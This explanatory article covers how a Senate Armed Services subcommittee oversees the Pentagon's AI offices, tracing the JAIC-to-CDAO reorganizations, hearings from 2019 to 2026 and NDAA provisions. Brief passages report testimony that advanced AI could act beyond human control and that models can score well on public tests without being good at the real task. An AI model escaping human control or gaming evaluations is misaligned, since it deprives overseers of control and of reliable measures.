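# Senate Armed Services Cybersecurity Subcommittee oversight of the Pentagon's AI offices

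## The subcommittee and the Pentagon AI offices it oversees

The Subcommittee on Cybersecurity is one of seven subcommittees of the US Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. The subcommittee mainly oversees the military's cyber forces. It is also one of the congressional panels that oversee the Department of Defense's (DoD) central artificial intelligence office. That office began in 2018 as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) and became the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022. "CDAO" also refers to the officer who heads the office. The office's official name has been the Super Intelligence Office since November 2026.

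Other panels oversee the same office: the full Armed Services Committee, its Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities, the House Armed Services Committee and its subcommittees, and the appropriations committees of both chambers. Their work overlaps, and senators do much of the drafting behind closed doors. So it is often impossible to show that this subcommittee was responsible for something Congress did about the office, even when the action itself is easy to document.

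### Origins and leaders

John McCain, then chairman of the full committee, created the subcommittee in January 2017, after Russian hacking during the 2016 election. He called cybersecurity "just too big an issue" and said Lindsey Graham would lead the panel, according to Morning Consult's *McCain Says Graham Will Head New Cybersecurity Subcommittee* (2017). Two weeks later the committee instead chose Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, with the Florida Democrat Bill Nelson as ranking member (the senior member from the minority party), according to Nextgov's *Rounds to Lead Senate Armed Services Cyber Panel* (2017). The new subcommittee took over responsibility for US Cyber Command, the military's command for operations in computer networks, from the Emerging Threats subcommittee, as Inside Cybersecurity's *Senate Armed Services details role of new cybersecurity subcommittee* noted. The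 two subcommittees now share oversight of AI.

Rounds has been its senior Republican ever since. He was chairman from 2017 through 2020, ranking member for the next four years and chairman again from 2025, according to Office of Sen. Mike Rounds' *Rounds to Chair Armed Services Cybersecurity Subcommittee in 119th Congress*. The senior Democrat has changed more often. Joe Manchin of West Virginia succeeded Nelson as ranking member in 2019 and was chairman from 2021 through 2024, while Democrats controlled the Senate. POPVOX's *Armed Services* lists Jacky Rosen of Nevada as the ranking member in 2026. Democrats won the Senate in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, so the chair will pass to a Democrat. Rosen is the obvious candidate, though committee assignments change with each new Congress.

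### What the written jurisdiction covers

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittees*, a short statement of what each subcommittee handles, assigns the Cybersecurity panel "policies and programs related to cyber forces and capabilities." The statement was still online in 2026 under a heading for the 2023–2024 Congress. The panel oversees Cyber Command, the cyber advisers of DoD and the military departments, and their chief information officers (CIOs), who run networks and computing. Its budget accounts include research on information technology and the purchase of cyber capabilities. The statement does not mention AI or the CDAO under this panel or any other.

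The Emerging Threats and Capabilities subcommittee oversees science and technology, special operations, intelligence and counterterrorism. Its list of officials and agencies includes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who is the Pentagon's research chief, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its budget line in the current statement is identical to the Airland subcommittee's line on Army and Air Force programs, which looks like a copying mistake. In December 2018, the Senate Armed Services Committee listed "technology base" research there instead, meaning the early-stage science that feeds later weapons programs.

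The 2018 version also lists no CIO under the Cybersecurity panel. So when DoD opened the JAIC under its CIO that year, the subcommittee's list did not cover the official in charge. The committee added the CIOs later.

These lists divide the Pentagon by office and budget account, but AI work spans those divisions. A program that finds intruders on a military network is clearly a cyber matter, while a laboratory project belongs with science and technology. Software that sorts contracts or supply records might fall to a third panel, Readiness and Management Support, whose jurisdiction includes "information technology management policy (excluding cyber)."

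### The tools of oversight

Hearings are the most visible tool. Some are open, such as the one on the security of DoD networks, whose transcript the Senate Armed Services Committee published as *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations* (2026). Others are closed because the witnesses discuss classified matters, and a single hearing may have both open and closed parts. In a posture hearing, officials defend their budget request and describe the state of their organization. Senators can follow up with written questions for the record, which the department answers in writing, often weeks later, for the printed transcript. These answers are often more detailed than the ones given in the hearing, where each senator has a few minutes.

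The subcommittee has more power during markup, when it amends and approves its part of the defense bill before the full committee takes up the whole. The Senate committee does most of its markup in private, and the subcommittee's draft then goes through the full committee, the Senate floor and negotiations with the House. Once a provision becomes law, readers can seldom tell from the public text who wrote it.

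Congress can use the bill and its accompanying committee report to require DoD to send reports and give briefings by set dates. It can also have its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), review the department. GAO found that a Pentagon office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of ten authorized posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

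The subcommittee cannot provide or withhold money. The NDAA authorizes programs and recommends sums for them, but the appropriations committees provide the money in a separate bill and may choose different figures. The CDAO's charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), reflects this division. It requires the office to send communications with Congress through the department's legislative affairs office, but to coordinate those with the appropriations committees through the comptroller, the department's chief financial officer.

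### From JAIC to CDAO

Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan established the JAIC in a memo of June 27, 2018. Section 238 of the NDAA for fiscal year (FY) 2019, which became law only that August, gave it a legal basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) quotes the aim, which was to "develop, mature, and transition artificial intelligence technologies into operational use."

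Shanahan put the center under the CIO, Dana Deasy, and told it to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. Smaller projects stayed with the service or agency that ran them, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). The center was also to build shared standards, tools and data, and to lead a few large efforts itself, including predictive maintenance (forecasting when equipment will fail) and disaster relief. That December, Deasy presented the center to a House Armed Services subcommittee, also named Emerging Threats and Capabilities, in *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2018).

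Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reorganized the offices again in December 2021, ordering the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) who would report directly to the Deputy Secretary. The CDAO's office would succeed the JAIC and supervise the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists. A follow-up memo, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), started the office on February 1, 2022, and brought in the Chief Data Officer's staff and Advana, an analytics platform from the comptroller's office. John Sherman, then the CIO, served as the first acting CDAO.

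Hicks divided responsibilities between the CDAO and older offices in a second memo the same day, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The CIO kept cybersecurity, cloud computing and networks. Research and Engineering led AI policy from basic research up to developmental prototypes. The CDAO took over from operational prototypes onward, leading the adoption of AI in actual use, and also led policy on responsible AI. The new officer was a Principal Staff Assistant, the same rank as the officials in charge of those older offices. The 2024 charter had the CDAO report directly to the Secretary of Defense, although later accounts describe the CDAO as reporting to the Deputy in practice.

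### The 2025 realignment

Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg ended that arrangement on August 14, 2025, by giving the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, immediate "authority, direction, and control" over the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*. Feinberg wanted a single official in charge of AI strategy, development and deployment, closer ties between researchers and users, and a permanent place for the department's big AI platforms. He gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy and 120 to recommend a future for Advana and for the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence for commanders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed the new reporting line in January 2026. *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), from the Department of War (DoD's secondary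 name since September 2025), made Michael the sole chief technology officer, with the CDAO among six organizations under his lead and subject to a yearly review.

Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the JAIC's first director, saw the move as a demotion. He said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025) that moving an office away from the Deputy Secretary signals to the force that "This isn't a priority," whatever the intent. He acknowledged that the change would make more sense if the department were much further along in using AI. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service also used the phrase "an effective demotion."

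Radha Iyengar Plumb, who had headed the CDAO until that January, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, raised a more specific objection in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025). They argued that the office's tools and policies would now have to pass through the ordinary administrative and budget process, which had slowed adoption before. They also thought that placing the office under research would mark AI as something still under study. Their best example is a system for linking commanders' data across the services. The CDAO led the work, and the system reached a first usable version in 18 months and worldwide deployment six months later. The example supports their argument because the office reported to the Deputy Secretary at the time, but it is only one program, described by an official who ran the office for part of that period.

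The department replied that the move would add no layers of review. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office no longer had to maintain its own business staff and could concentrate on delivery. If anything, he said, the move had made AI "more prominent." Mike Brown, a former director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, also supported the move. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, he called the earlier spread of innovation offices confusing and welcomed a "rational design."

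Nearly everyone in this argument has run the office, works in it or ran a neighboring office, so the results deserve more weight than the testimony. The clearest result is GenAI.mil, a platform launched after the move that gives DoD personnel access to commercial AI models. By the CDAO's count, it had a million users and nearly 40 million prompts by mid-2026. That is about 40 prompts per user, which doesn't show how deeply people use it but is hard to reconcile with a prediction that AI would stall in the research office. The new reporting line may not deserve the credit, however. Hegseth issued an AI strategy in January 2026 and assigned the CDAO seven "pace-setting projects" under it, and an office with the Secretary's personal backing may do well wherever it sits in the organization. Shanahan worries about what happens to the office when a Secretary's attention goes elsewhere, and a single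 year under an enthusiastic Secretary cannot test that.

### Which Senate panel has the stronger claim

Set beside the committee's lists, each move of the office also changed which subcommittee had a claim to the official above it.

| Office and starting date | Reported to | Subcommittee with that official on its list |
|---|---|---|
| JAIC, June 2018 | Chief Information Officer | None in 2018; Cybersecurity in the later statement |
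| CDAO, February 2022 | Deputy Secretary | None |
| CDAO, August 2025 | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Emerging Threats and Capabilities |

On paper, then, the 2025 move gave Emerging Threats the stronger claim. Joni Ernst chairs that panel in 2026, and Elissa Slotkin is the ranking member. The move also gave the Senate a more direct line of accountability, because Michael, unlike the CDAO, needs Senate confirmation. He had a nomination hearing before the Armed Services Committee in 2025.

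The Cybersecurity subcommittee still has a claim to oversee the CDAO because of the subjects it covers. It oversees the CIO, who runs the networks and cloud services on which the CDAO's tools depend, and Cyber Command, a natural user of AI for attack and defense. It has also continued to hold AI hearings. Nothing in the published lists bars two subcommittees from questioning the same office, and the full committee can take up any matter itself. The more likely problem is that each subcommittee will examine the part of AI closest to its own work and neither will follow the office as a whole.

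Overseeing the Pentagon's AI offices requires knowing which officials to question. On November 13, 2026, DoD announced that it was renaming the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order that agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that existing programs would continue. The office's rebuilt website identified only its head, Cameron Stanley, and Mapes. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven program. Savan Kong, a former DoD official, told Vincent that this "isn't a minor detail."

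Congress could set the CDAO's reporting line by law. The FY2024 NDAA did this for DIU by having its director report directly to the Secretary, and the Congressional Research Service has raised the same option for the CDAO. Hegseth's 2026 reorganization preserved the DIU director's legal access to the Secretary but kept the CDAO under Michael. A similar law for the CDAO would address Shanahan's complaint, but the office would then report, as it did in 2022, to an official who is not on any subcommittee's oversight list.

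## The AI hearings of 2019 to 2026

Jack Shanahan, JAIC's first director, testified in March 2019 before the Senate's Emerging Threats subcommittee, not the Cybersecurity subcommittee. The Cybersecurity subcommittee held open hearings on AI in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and AI came up at three of its hearings on other subjects in 2025 and 2026. No JAIC or CDAO official testified in the open part of any of these six hearings, though CDAO heads have testified publicly in the House. The subcommittee's transcripts mention only one session with CDAO, a closed one in March 2025.

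| Date | Subject | Where the public witnesses worked |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2022 | AI in cyber operations | Microsoft, Georgetown University, Google |
| April 19, 2023 | AI for DoD operations | RAND, Palantir, Shift5 |
| March 25, 2025 | AI and cyber capabilities | RAND, Scale AI, Cohere |
| April 9, 2025 | Cyber Command's budget request | Cyber Command |
| January 28, 2026 | Plan for building cyber forces | DoD's cyber policy office, Cyber Command, Joint Staff |
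| March 24, 2026 | Security of DoD networks | DoD's CIO, Defense Information Systems Agency |

Nine outside witnesses spoke at the three public hearings devoted to AI. Six worked for technology companies with a commercial interest in defense work. Two came from RAND, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers for the Pentagon, and one came from Georgetown.

### A grade for the Pentagon

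Joe Manchin, then the chairman, opened the 2022 hearing by arguing that the United States could never match China in numbers of cyber personnel and would have to automate. His example was the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers got into thousands of networks through one company's software but exploited only some of them because they had to do it by hand. An attacker with AI could exploit them all. Manchin said DoD was benefiting from the AI in commercial security products such as Microsoft's Defender, but added, without giving figures, that "direct DoD investment in cyber AI is lagging" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace*, 2022).

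Georgetown researcher Andrew Lohn described a 2016 DARPA contest in which fully automated systems defended themselves while breaking into one another. The winner played human teams the next day and finished last, though it led some of them at times. The United States had not repeated the contest, while China had held at least seven of its own. Lohn told Senator Mark Kelly that continuing the effort would take tens of millions of dollars. He also warned that better tools for finding software flaws could make matters worse, because organizations are slow to install the fixes. He wanted more work on deploying patches, where he thought the biggest gains lay.

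Before Kelly's turn, Mike Rounds had asked the witnesses to grade DoD's use of AI. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, answered that he would give "most of this country a D, maybe a C minus." He was comparing the whole country with what AI could do, and his first example was health care. He declined to call DoD failing and praised its "energetic catch-up." Lohn hesitated to give a letter but would not go as low as a D, and pointed out that DoD has to use AI where enemies are trying to break it. Andrew Moore, who ran AI for Google's cloud business, gave no grade. None of the three suggested a measure that the senators could have checked at a later hearing, such as the time DoD takes to put a new tool into use.

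Moore's reply mattered more for the CDAO, which had opened three months earlier. He welcomed the new post and said DoD would succeed only through a central effort to apply one AI strategy across the department. He worried that the new chief would not get enough backing from the government and the Pentagon's leadership to change how the department works. "So please give support to your central AI leaders," he told the senators. Three years later, critics of the CDAO's move under Research and Engineering made much the same argument.

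Google stood to gain if the Pentagon used more AI, and Moore promoted the industry's tools. But unlike a typical vendor, he also wanted the armed services to have people who could build a defense against a new kind of attack themselves, ideally in less than a day. He called it a "nightmare" that the government might instead respond by starting a procurement process to find a contractor.

### Praise, proposals and the pause

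By April 2023 Manchin was pleased with the CDAO, which he said had quickly made "positive progress in both sides of the job," meaning better data and wider use of AI (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He cited no example, and nobody from the office was present.

Josh Lospinoso, the head of Shift5, testified that most major weapon systems were not ready for AI because the vast majority of the data they generate is never collected. He said that sometimes nobody had paid for the collection equipment, and sometimes the big defense contractors restricted access to the data so that they could sell further products that used it. He wanted DoD to own that data and to fund its collection on older weapons. Another witness, Palantir's chief technology officer Shyam Sankar, complained that nobody could use the leading language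 models on a secret or top-secret network.

Sankar and Lospinoso also differed over where to begin. Lospinoso wanted DoD to treat the "unglamorous work" of cleaning and labeling data as a serious foundation for AI. Sankar thought it was a mistake to wait for perfect data and wanted DoD to give AI to its users as early as possible, then improve it. Both could cite Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to apply AI to military intelligence. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, recalled that the hard part of Maven had been cleaning data and connecting networks. Sankar replied that only the algorithms had revealed how bad the data was. The senators did not pursue the disagreement, though it directly affects the CDAO, which has to both prepare data and field AI with one budget.

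Each company's advice also suited its business. Shift5 sells technology for collecting and protecting data aboard military vehicles and aircraft, and Palantir sells the kind of software that Sankar wanted DoD to buy instead of "starting from scratch." Sankar said a tenth of a percent of the defense budget would bring leading commercial technology to the forces, and that DoD should spend at least 5 percent on capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries." He did not explain how he arrived at these shares, which come to roughly $800 million and $40 billion of a budget above $800 billion.

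Matheny's main proposals would have put obligations on the industry. He suggested that DoD use its contracts to make cloud companies check the identity of every customer, including those with no connection to defense, before the customer trained a large AI model, and to make AI developers protect their models from theft. He also proposed using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to make companies report large computing clusters and training runs. The contract terms were the most practical for the subcommittee, since Congress routinely writes contracting rules into the NDAA.

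Rounds raised a recent open letter from AI experts and industry leaders calling for a pause in AI development. He thought the greater risk was that rivals would "leap ahead" during one, and all three witnesses agreed. Matheny said a verifiable international agreement would be close to impossible, and that it was unclear what the United States would do with the time. Sankar asked what would be different after "five months and 29 days" of a pause. Lospinoso expected adversaries to keep developing AI anyway. All three still supported some form of regulation. Matheny wanted a licensing system for large models, Sankar said he would welcome a regulatory approach, and Lospinoso thought rules were necessary because technical controls would not be enough.

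Later, when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what kept the witnesses up at night, Matheny volunteered that the strongest argument for a pause was that American AI laboratories needed time to improve their security so that adversaries would be less likely to steal their models. This is a better argument than the one Rounds had rejected, because it doesn't depend on China pausing too. If a rival can steal the leading model, racing ahead also helps the rival, so a delay spent on security might preserve more of the American lead than it loses. But laboratories would have to actually spend the delay on security, and Matheny's contract rules might achieve the same thing without a delay. Nobody responded to the point. The transcript notes technical problems at that moment, and Manchin moved on to data.

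Manchin wanted to legislate on AI. He compared it with the early internet, which he thought Congress had left alone for too long, and asked the witnesses to send their ideas for safeguards within 30 to 60 days so that the subcommittee could start on a bill. He repeated this informal request as he left. The hearing record does not show whether the witnesses answered it.

### The closed session of March 2025

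The CDAO finally appeared before the subcommittee on March 25, 2025. Rounds, by then chairman, opened the public hearing by saying that the senators had just heard from Cyber Command, DARPA and the CDAO in closed session, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). The public hearing lasted 58 minutes. Rounds and Jacky Rosen, at her first hearing as ranking member, were the only senators recorded as present.

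Jim Mitre of RAND warned about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. He said it might give one country a sudden decisive weapon, such as a first cyber strike that prevents any cyber retaliation. It might also shift military power more gradually, help amateurs make dangerous weapons, act beyond human control, or push countries into a destabilizing race. He advised the government to track what private companies were building, let military users experiment with it, and prepare plans for emergencies, including a loss of control. He thought DoD's main weakness was that it gave too little attention to where AI would be in a few years.

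The two company witnesses focused on buying and using AI now. Dan Tadross of Scale AI, who had helped set up JAIC as a Marine, wanted a department-wide data system, a five-year goal for using AI widely, and faster purchasing. He said China had spent at least $1.2 billion on labeling data in the previous year, against less than $100 million in the United States. Data labeling is a large part of Scale's business, so the comparison was also a sales argument. His claim that DoD had "not launched a new AI program in nearly a decade" was weaker, because he had helped launch JAIC within that decade and said in the same statement that Scale was deploying an AI planning effort called Thunderforge for two military commands. He may have meant a formal program with its own long-term funding, but he did not specify that.

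David Ferris of Cohere, which builds AI models for governments and businesses, recommended smaller models fitted to particular missions and rules to keep DoD from depending on a single supplier. Cohere itself sells smaller, adaptable models of this kind. Ferris said contracting officers can buy without competition below $250,000, and he proposed raising that limit, at least for urgent AI needs. This could speed up small purchases, but it would also remove a check on them.

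Rosen asked how Congress could write safeguards that allowed oversight without holding back innovation. Both company witnesses answered that AI systems can score well on public tests without being good at the real task, and that DoD needed its own tests. Tadross said Scale had built such tests with the CDAO, using questions that were new to the models. This was the most concrete statement about the CDAO's work in the open session. Keeping questions hidden makes a test harder to game but also harder for outsiders to check, and Scale was selling AI to DoD. Neither senator asked who would review a test that a vendor had helped write.

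Near the end of the hearing, Rounds came close to asking about the CDAO's performance when he asked whether there was a place where companies could bring DoD their products and DoD could bring companies its problems. Mitre said there was no structured way to do this. Tadross said the closest thing he had seen was Project Maven, and Ferris called the process ad hoc. None of the three mentioned the CDAO, which had been leading AI adoption across the department for three years. They may have overlooked it or been thinking of something broader, but no one asked a follow-up question despite the obvious opening.

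The senators may have asked that question in a closed session an hour earlier, which was probably the only setting in which the CDAO could have described its cyber work in detail. The public knows that the session took place and which organizations attended, but not whether the senators challenged the office or only received a briefing, or what the office promised to do. The public also heard the suppliers' complaints about the Pentagon but not the Pentagon's reply.

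### The Cyber Command AI roadmap

The FY2023 NDAA required a roadmap for using AI in the military's cyber forces, and Congress received a briefing on it in early 2024. On April 9, 2025, Rounds asked Lieutenant General William Hartman, the acting head of Cyber Command, what the command had done to speed up the roadmap's "capabilities and milestones." A Chinese company had released DeepSeek-R1, a powerful language model, earlier that year, and Rounds thought the competition had become much faster.

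Hartman said the roadmap laid out a five-year plan, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The command had decided it could add most by carrying out the plan. It moved most of the headquarters staff working on AI into the Cyber National Mission Force, the unit that defends the country against foreign hackers, and hired more specialists. They ran 90-day trials, expanding the ones that worked and dropping the others. He said trials on DoD's own network had gone well. The command had also added language models to its offensive tools and to the kits its teams use to search partners' networks for intruders.

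Hartman's answer was fuller than most in these hearings, but he did not say which milestones the command had met or brought forward. He named the National Security Agency and DARPA as partners and spoke of working with "the Department" on long-term funding. He did not mention the CDAO, and Rounds did not ask about it, so the exchange leaves the office's part in the roadmap unclear.

The written answers added little. Senator Tom Cotton submitted five questions under the heading of artificial intelligence, including one on whether the command had changed its strategy after DeepSeek and one on how DoD kept its own and its suppliers' AI secure. Hartman answered three of them only in a classified annex and a fourth in a single public sentence. His answer to a separate question about the cyber workforce was more useful. He wrote that AI "copilots" and assistants that could carry out tasks for cyber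 staff were "not yet fielded" and that the command planned to start deploying them in FY2026. So in spring 2025 the command had language models in some of its specialist tools but did not yet have much of the help it expected AI to give its ordinary workforce.

Hartman reported further progress on January 28, 2026, at a hearing on Cyber Command 2.0, a plan to change how the military recruits, trains and keeps cyber personnel. He said that "we are operating AI for mission outcomes" and no longer running trials to learn. He listed uses including detecting threats, automating some defenses and planning operations, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department's Cyber Force Generation Plan* (2026), but gave no figures for how well they worked.

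Cyber Command's chief AI officer now reported directly to Hartman, and a new innovation center would be the command's main point of contact with industry. The command was building its own AI leadership alongside the CDAO's because Hartman wanted AI, data and operations to be designed together from the start. This arrangement may well suit a command with unusual needs, but it makes it harder for Congress to hold one office responsible when a tool is late or a purchase duplicates another.

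At the same hearing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand cited reports that China had approved imports of H200 chips, which are advanced AI processors, for three of its large technology companies. She asked how the sales would affect China's ability to target American forces and infrastructure. Hartman said he had not studied the matter and would send an answer.

### The Anthropic dispute

The sharpest public questioning about AI came on March 24, 2026, at a hearing on network security. DoD had designated Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, a supply-chain risk. On March 6, Kirsten Davies, the department's CIO, had signed a memo ordering the removal of Anthropic's products from DoD systems within 180 days. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the full committee, told Davies that the law required DoD to send Congress a summary of the risks and of the milder measures it had considered. He said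 the committee had received neither.

Davies answered that DoD had followed every step the law required. She would not discuss the reasons because the matter was in court, but said the department had offered a briefing and had that morning provided a court filing containing the risk analysis. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, Rounds checked with the staff and sided with Reed, saying he did not believe the notice had arrived. His statement carried some weight because he was a Republican chairman questioning a Republican administration.

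Reed also asked what replacing Anthropic's products would cost. Davies did not know and promised to find out. When he asked whether the military was using Claude in its operations in Iran, she said "the use of the system is active right now." Reed found it odd to keep using something the department considered a risk. Davies replied that the 180-day period, with a process for exceptions, would prevent any disruption to the forces. Rounds asked whether there was still room to negotiate, because other companies had told the senators that they also had Anthropic's technology in their systems. Davies referred the question to the department's lawyers.

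Davies had signed the order, so she was the right witness to question about it. But the cost of replacing a widely used AI model is also a question for the CDAO, which had no witness at the hearing. "CDAO" appears once in the transcript, in testimony about cyber defense, and seems to be a mistake for a "common data analytics platform" that the witness had just mentioned.

Rosen also complained more broadly that DoD had not been "particularly timely or forthcoming" with information and that there was a "trust deficit," though she thought the department could fix it by answering the committee's requests. When she asked how DoD protected its AI systems and their data from tampering, Davies cited a handbook on AI security risks that her office had published in July 2025. Rounds told Davies that the subcommittee had "a real interest" in the Anthropic decision and would probably want the details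 in a classified setting. The open hearing ended after 46 minutes, and a closed session was due to begin at 3:30 that afternoon.

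## Defense bills, budgets and audits of the AI office

At the hearings, the subcommittee heard advice, complaints and promises of later answers. Congress creates binding duties mainly through the NDAA, and the full committee, the Senate or House and Senate negotiators can still change or drop a provision the subcommittee approves in markup.

The Senate committee approved its FY2027 bill after "a week of closed-door sessions," according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The committee publishes the bill and an explanatory report, but it normally doesn't credit paragraphs in either to a particular senator or subcommittee. The last stage is also fast. Negotiators released the FY2026 compromise on December 7, 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), and it became law on December 18.

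In July 2025 Mike Rounds, the subcommittee's chairman, introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which would have required DoD to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by April 1, 2026. The final FY2026 NDAA created a steering committee with the same deadline and a broader name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, so Rounds has a good claim to the idea. The subcommittee has a weaker claim, because Rounds introduced his bill eleven days after the full committee released its report on the NDAA, and the idea may have entered the defense bill only after the subcommittee had finished its markup.

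The law's main AI provisions are in a title on cyberspace, which fits the Senate subcommittee's subject. But the House Armed Services Committee has a cyber subcommittee too, so the placement doesn't show that the provisions came from the Senate one.

### New duties in the FY2026 law

Three sections of the FY2026 NDAA give the CDAO new work.

| Section | What it creates | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
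| 1533 | Team to assess AI models, led by the CDAO | Team by June 1, 2026; assessment framework by June 1, 2027; major systems assessed by January 1, 2028 |
| 1534 | Task force on AI "sandboxes" | Task force by April 1, 2026; briefing to Congress by August 1, 2026 |
| 1535 | AI Futures Steering Committee, with the CDAO as a member | Committee by April 1, 2026; report by January 31, 2027 |

The assessment team has the largest job. It must write one framework for judging the AI models that DoD uses, covering performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. It must also write guidelines for choosing future models and a process for approving new uses. The team must brief Congress within 30 days of each major milestone.

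*Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI* (Maher, 2025) reports that the Senate committee's version would have had the department's AI head establish this team. The final law gives that task to the Secretary of Defense, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, but the CDAO still leads the team. The change probably helps the CDAO, because a team set up in the Secretary's name should find it easier to get decisions from people who outrank its leader. The members include service acquisition chiefs, CIOs and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who has been the CDAO's superior since the 2025 realignment.

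*The NDAA*, by Institute for Law & AI analysts Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), points to weaknesses in the section: Congress set no minimum standard for a model's performance, left terms such as "governance structures" undefined, and allowed a year and a half for the framework. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth 120 days to update DoD's procurement processes so that it could quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors. That deadline fell in early October, eight months before the framework is due, so DoD has had to revise how it buys models before deciding how to evaluate them.

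The law requires assessments only of "major" systems, those with at least 500 users a year in DoD, and exempts systems still in research or testing. GenAI.mil easily meets the user threshold, but a tool that a few dozen Cyber Command specialists use to attack foreign networks would not, even if a mistake with it could do far more damage than a bad answer from an office chatbot. Basumallik and colleagues argued that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The subcommittee oversees Cyber Command, so it is well placed to ask about this gap.

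The steering committee has a broader subject and fewer resources. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. In its report, the committee must forecast where advanced AI is heading, including artificial general intelligence, and assess what rivals are doing. It must also propose a policy for adopting such systems, along with safeguards that keep people in charge of decisions. Jim Mitre of RAND told the subcommittee in March 2025 that DoD paid too little attention to these questions. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before the report is due. The committee ends on December 31, 2027.

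By June 30, 2026, no public sign had emerged that DoD had created the committee, though the law does not require the department to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth in a March letter for a briefing within 60 days. A letter from one senator has limited influence, but busy officials may give the work more attention if they expect questions about it.

The sandboxes under section 1534 are isolated computing environments where staff can try AI tools without affecting live systems. Congress wanted them to serve beginners as well as experts. The section contains little detail on how a successful experiment would move into regular use, which has long been the harder step for the Pentagon.

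Two other provisions bear on questions the hearings left open. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), yearly reviews of Cyber Command's budget must now cover its AI spending and whether that spending matches the AI roadmap's milestones. Rounds had asked about those milestones in April 2025 and received a general answer. The law also restricts funding for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the effort to link commanders' data that Plumb and Horowitz presented as a CDAO success. The restriction lasts until DoD supplies a framework for guiding the investment and measuring progress, which gives officials a much stronger reason to answer than a reporting deadline does.

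Congress and the department also differ on the risks of moving quickly. Section 1513 requires DoD to write security standards for AI contractors and to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth had already concluded, on a similar question, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." DoD had to update Congress on its progress on the standards by June 16, 2026.

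### The Senate's FY2027 bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its FY2027 bill, S. 4784, 18 to 9 on June 12, 2026. The House committee had approved its version 44 to 12 eight days earlier. The Senate bill contains more than a dozen AI provisions, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026). It would require DoD to build a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks with little supervision. It would also require a strategy for data centers, including private ones on military bases, by 2028.

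The bill would apparently leave the CDAO's position unchanged, since neither Field nor MeriTalk lists a new reporting line for the office among the bill's organizational changes. But it would create an Under Secretary of Defense for cyber, information and networks, who would also serve as CIO and principal cyber adviser. The subcommittee oversees both roles, so it would have one senior official to question about them. That official would hold the same rank as Emil Michael, who controls the CDAO. The two would share responsibility for military AI, with the new under secretary running the networks and Michael running the tools that depend on them. Audits have already found confusion over the boundary between the CIO and the CDAO, and the change could either settle it or turn it into a dispute between under secretaries.

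Congress had not finished the FY2027 NDAA at the start of December 2026. On December 3, members were still considering stricter chip export controls for the bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

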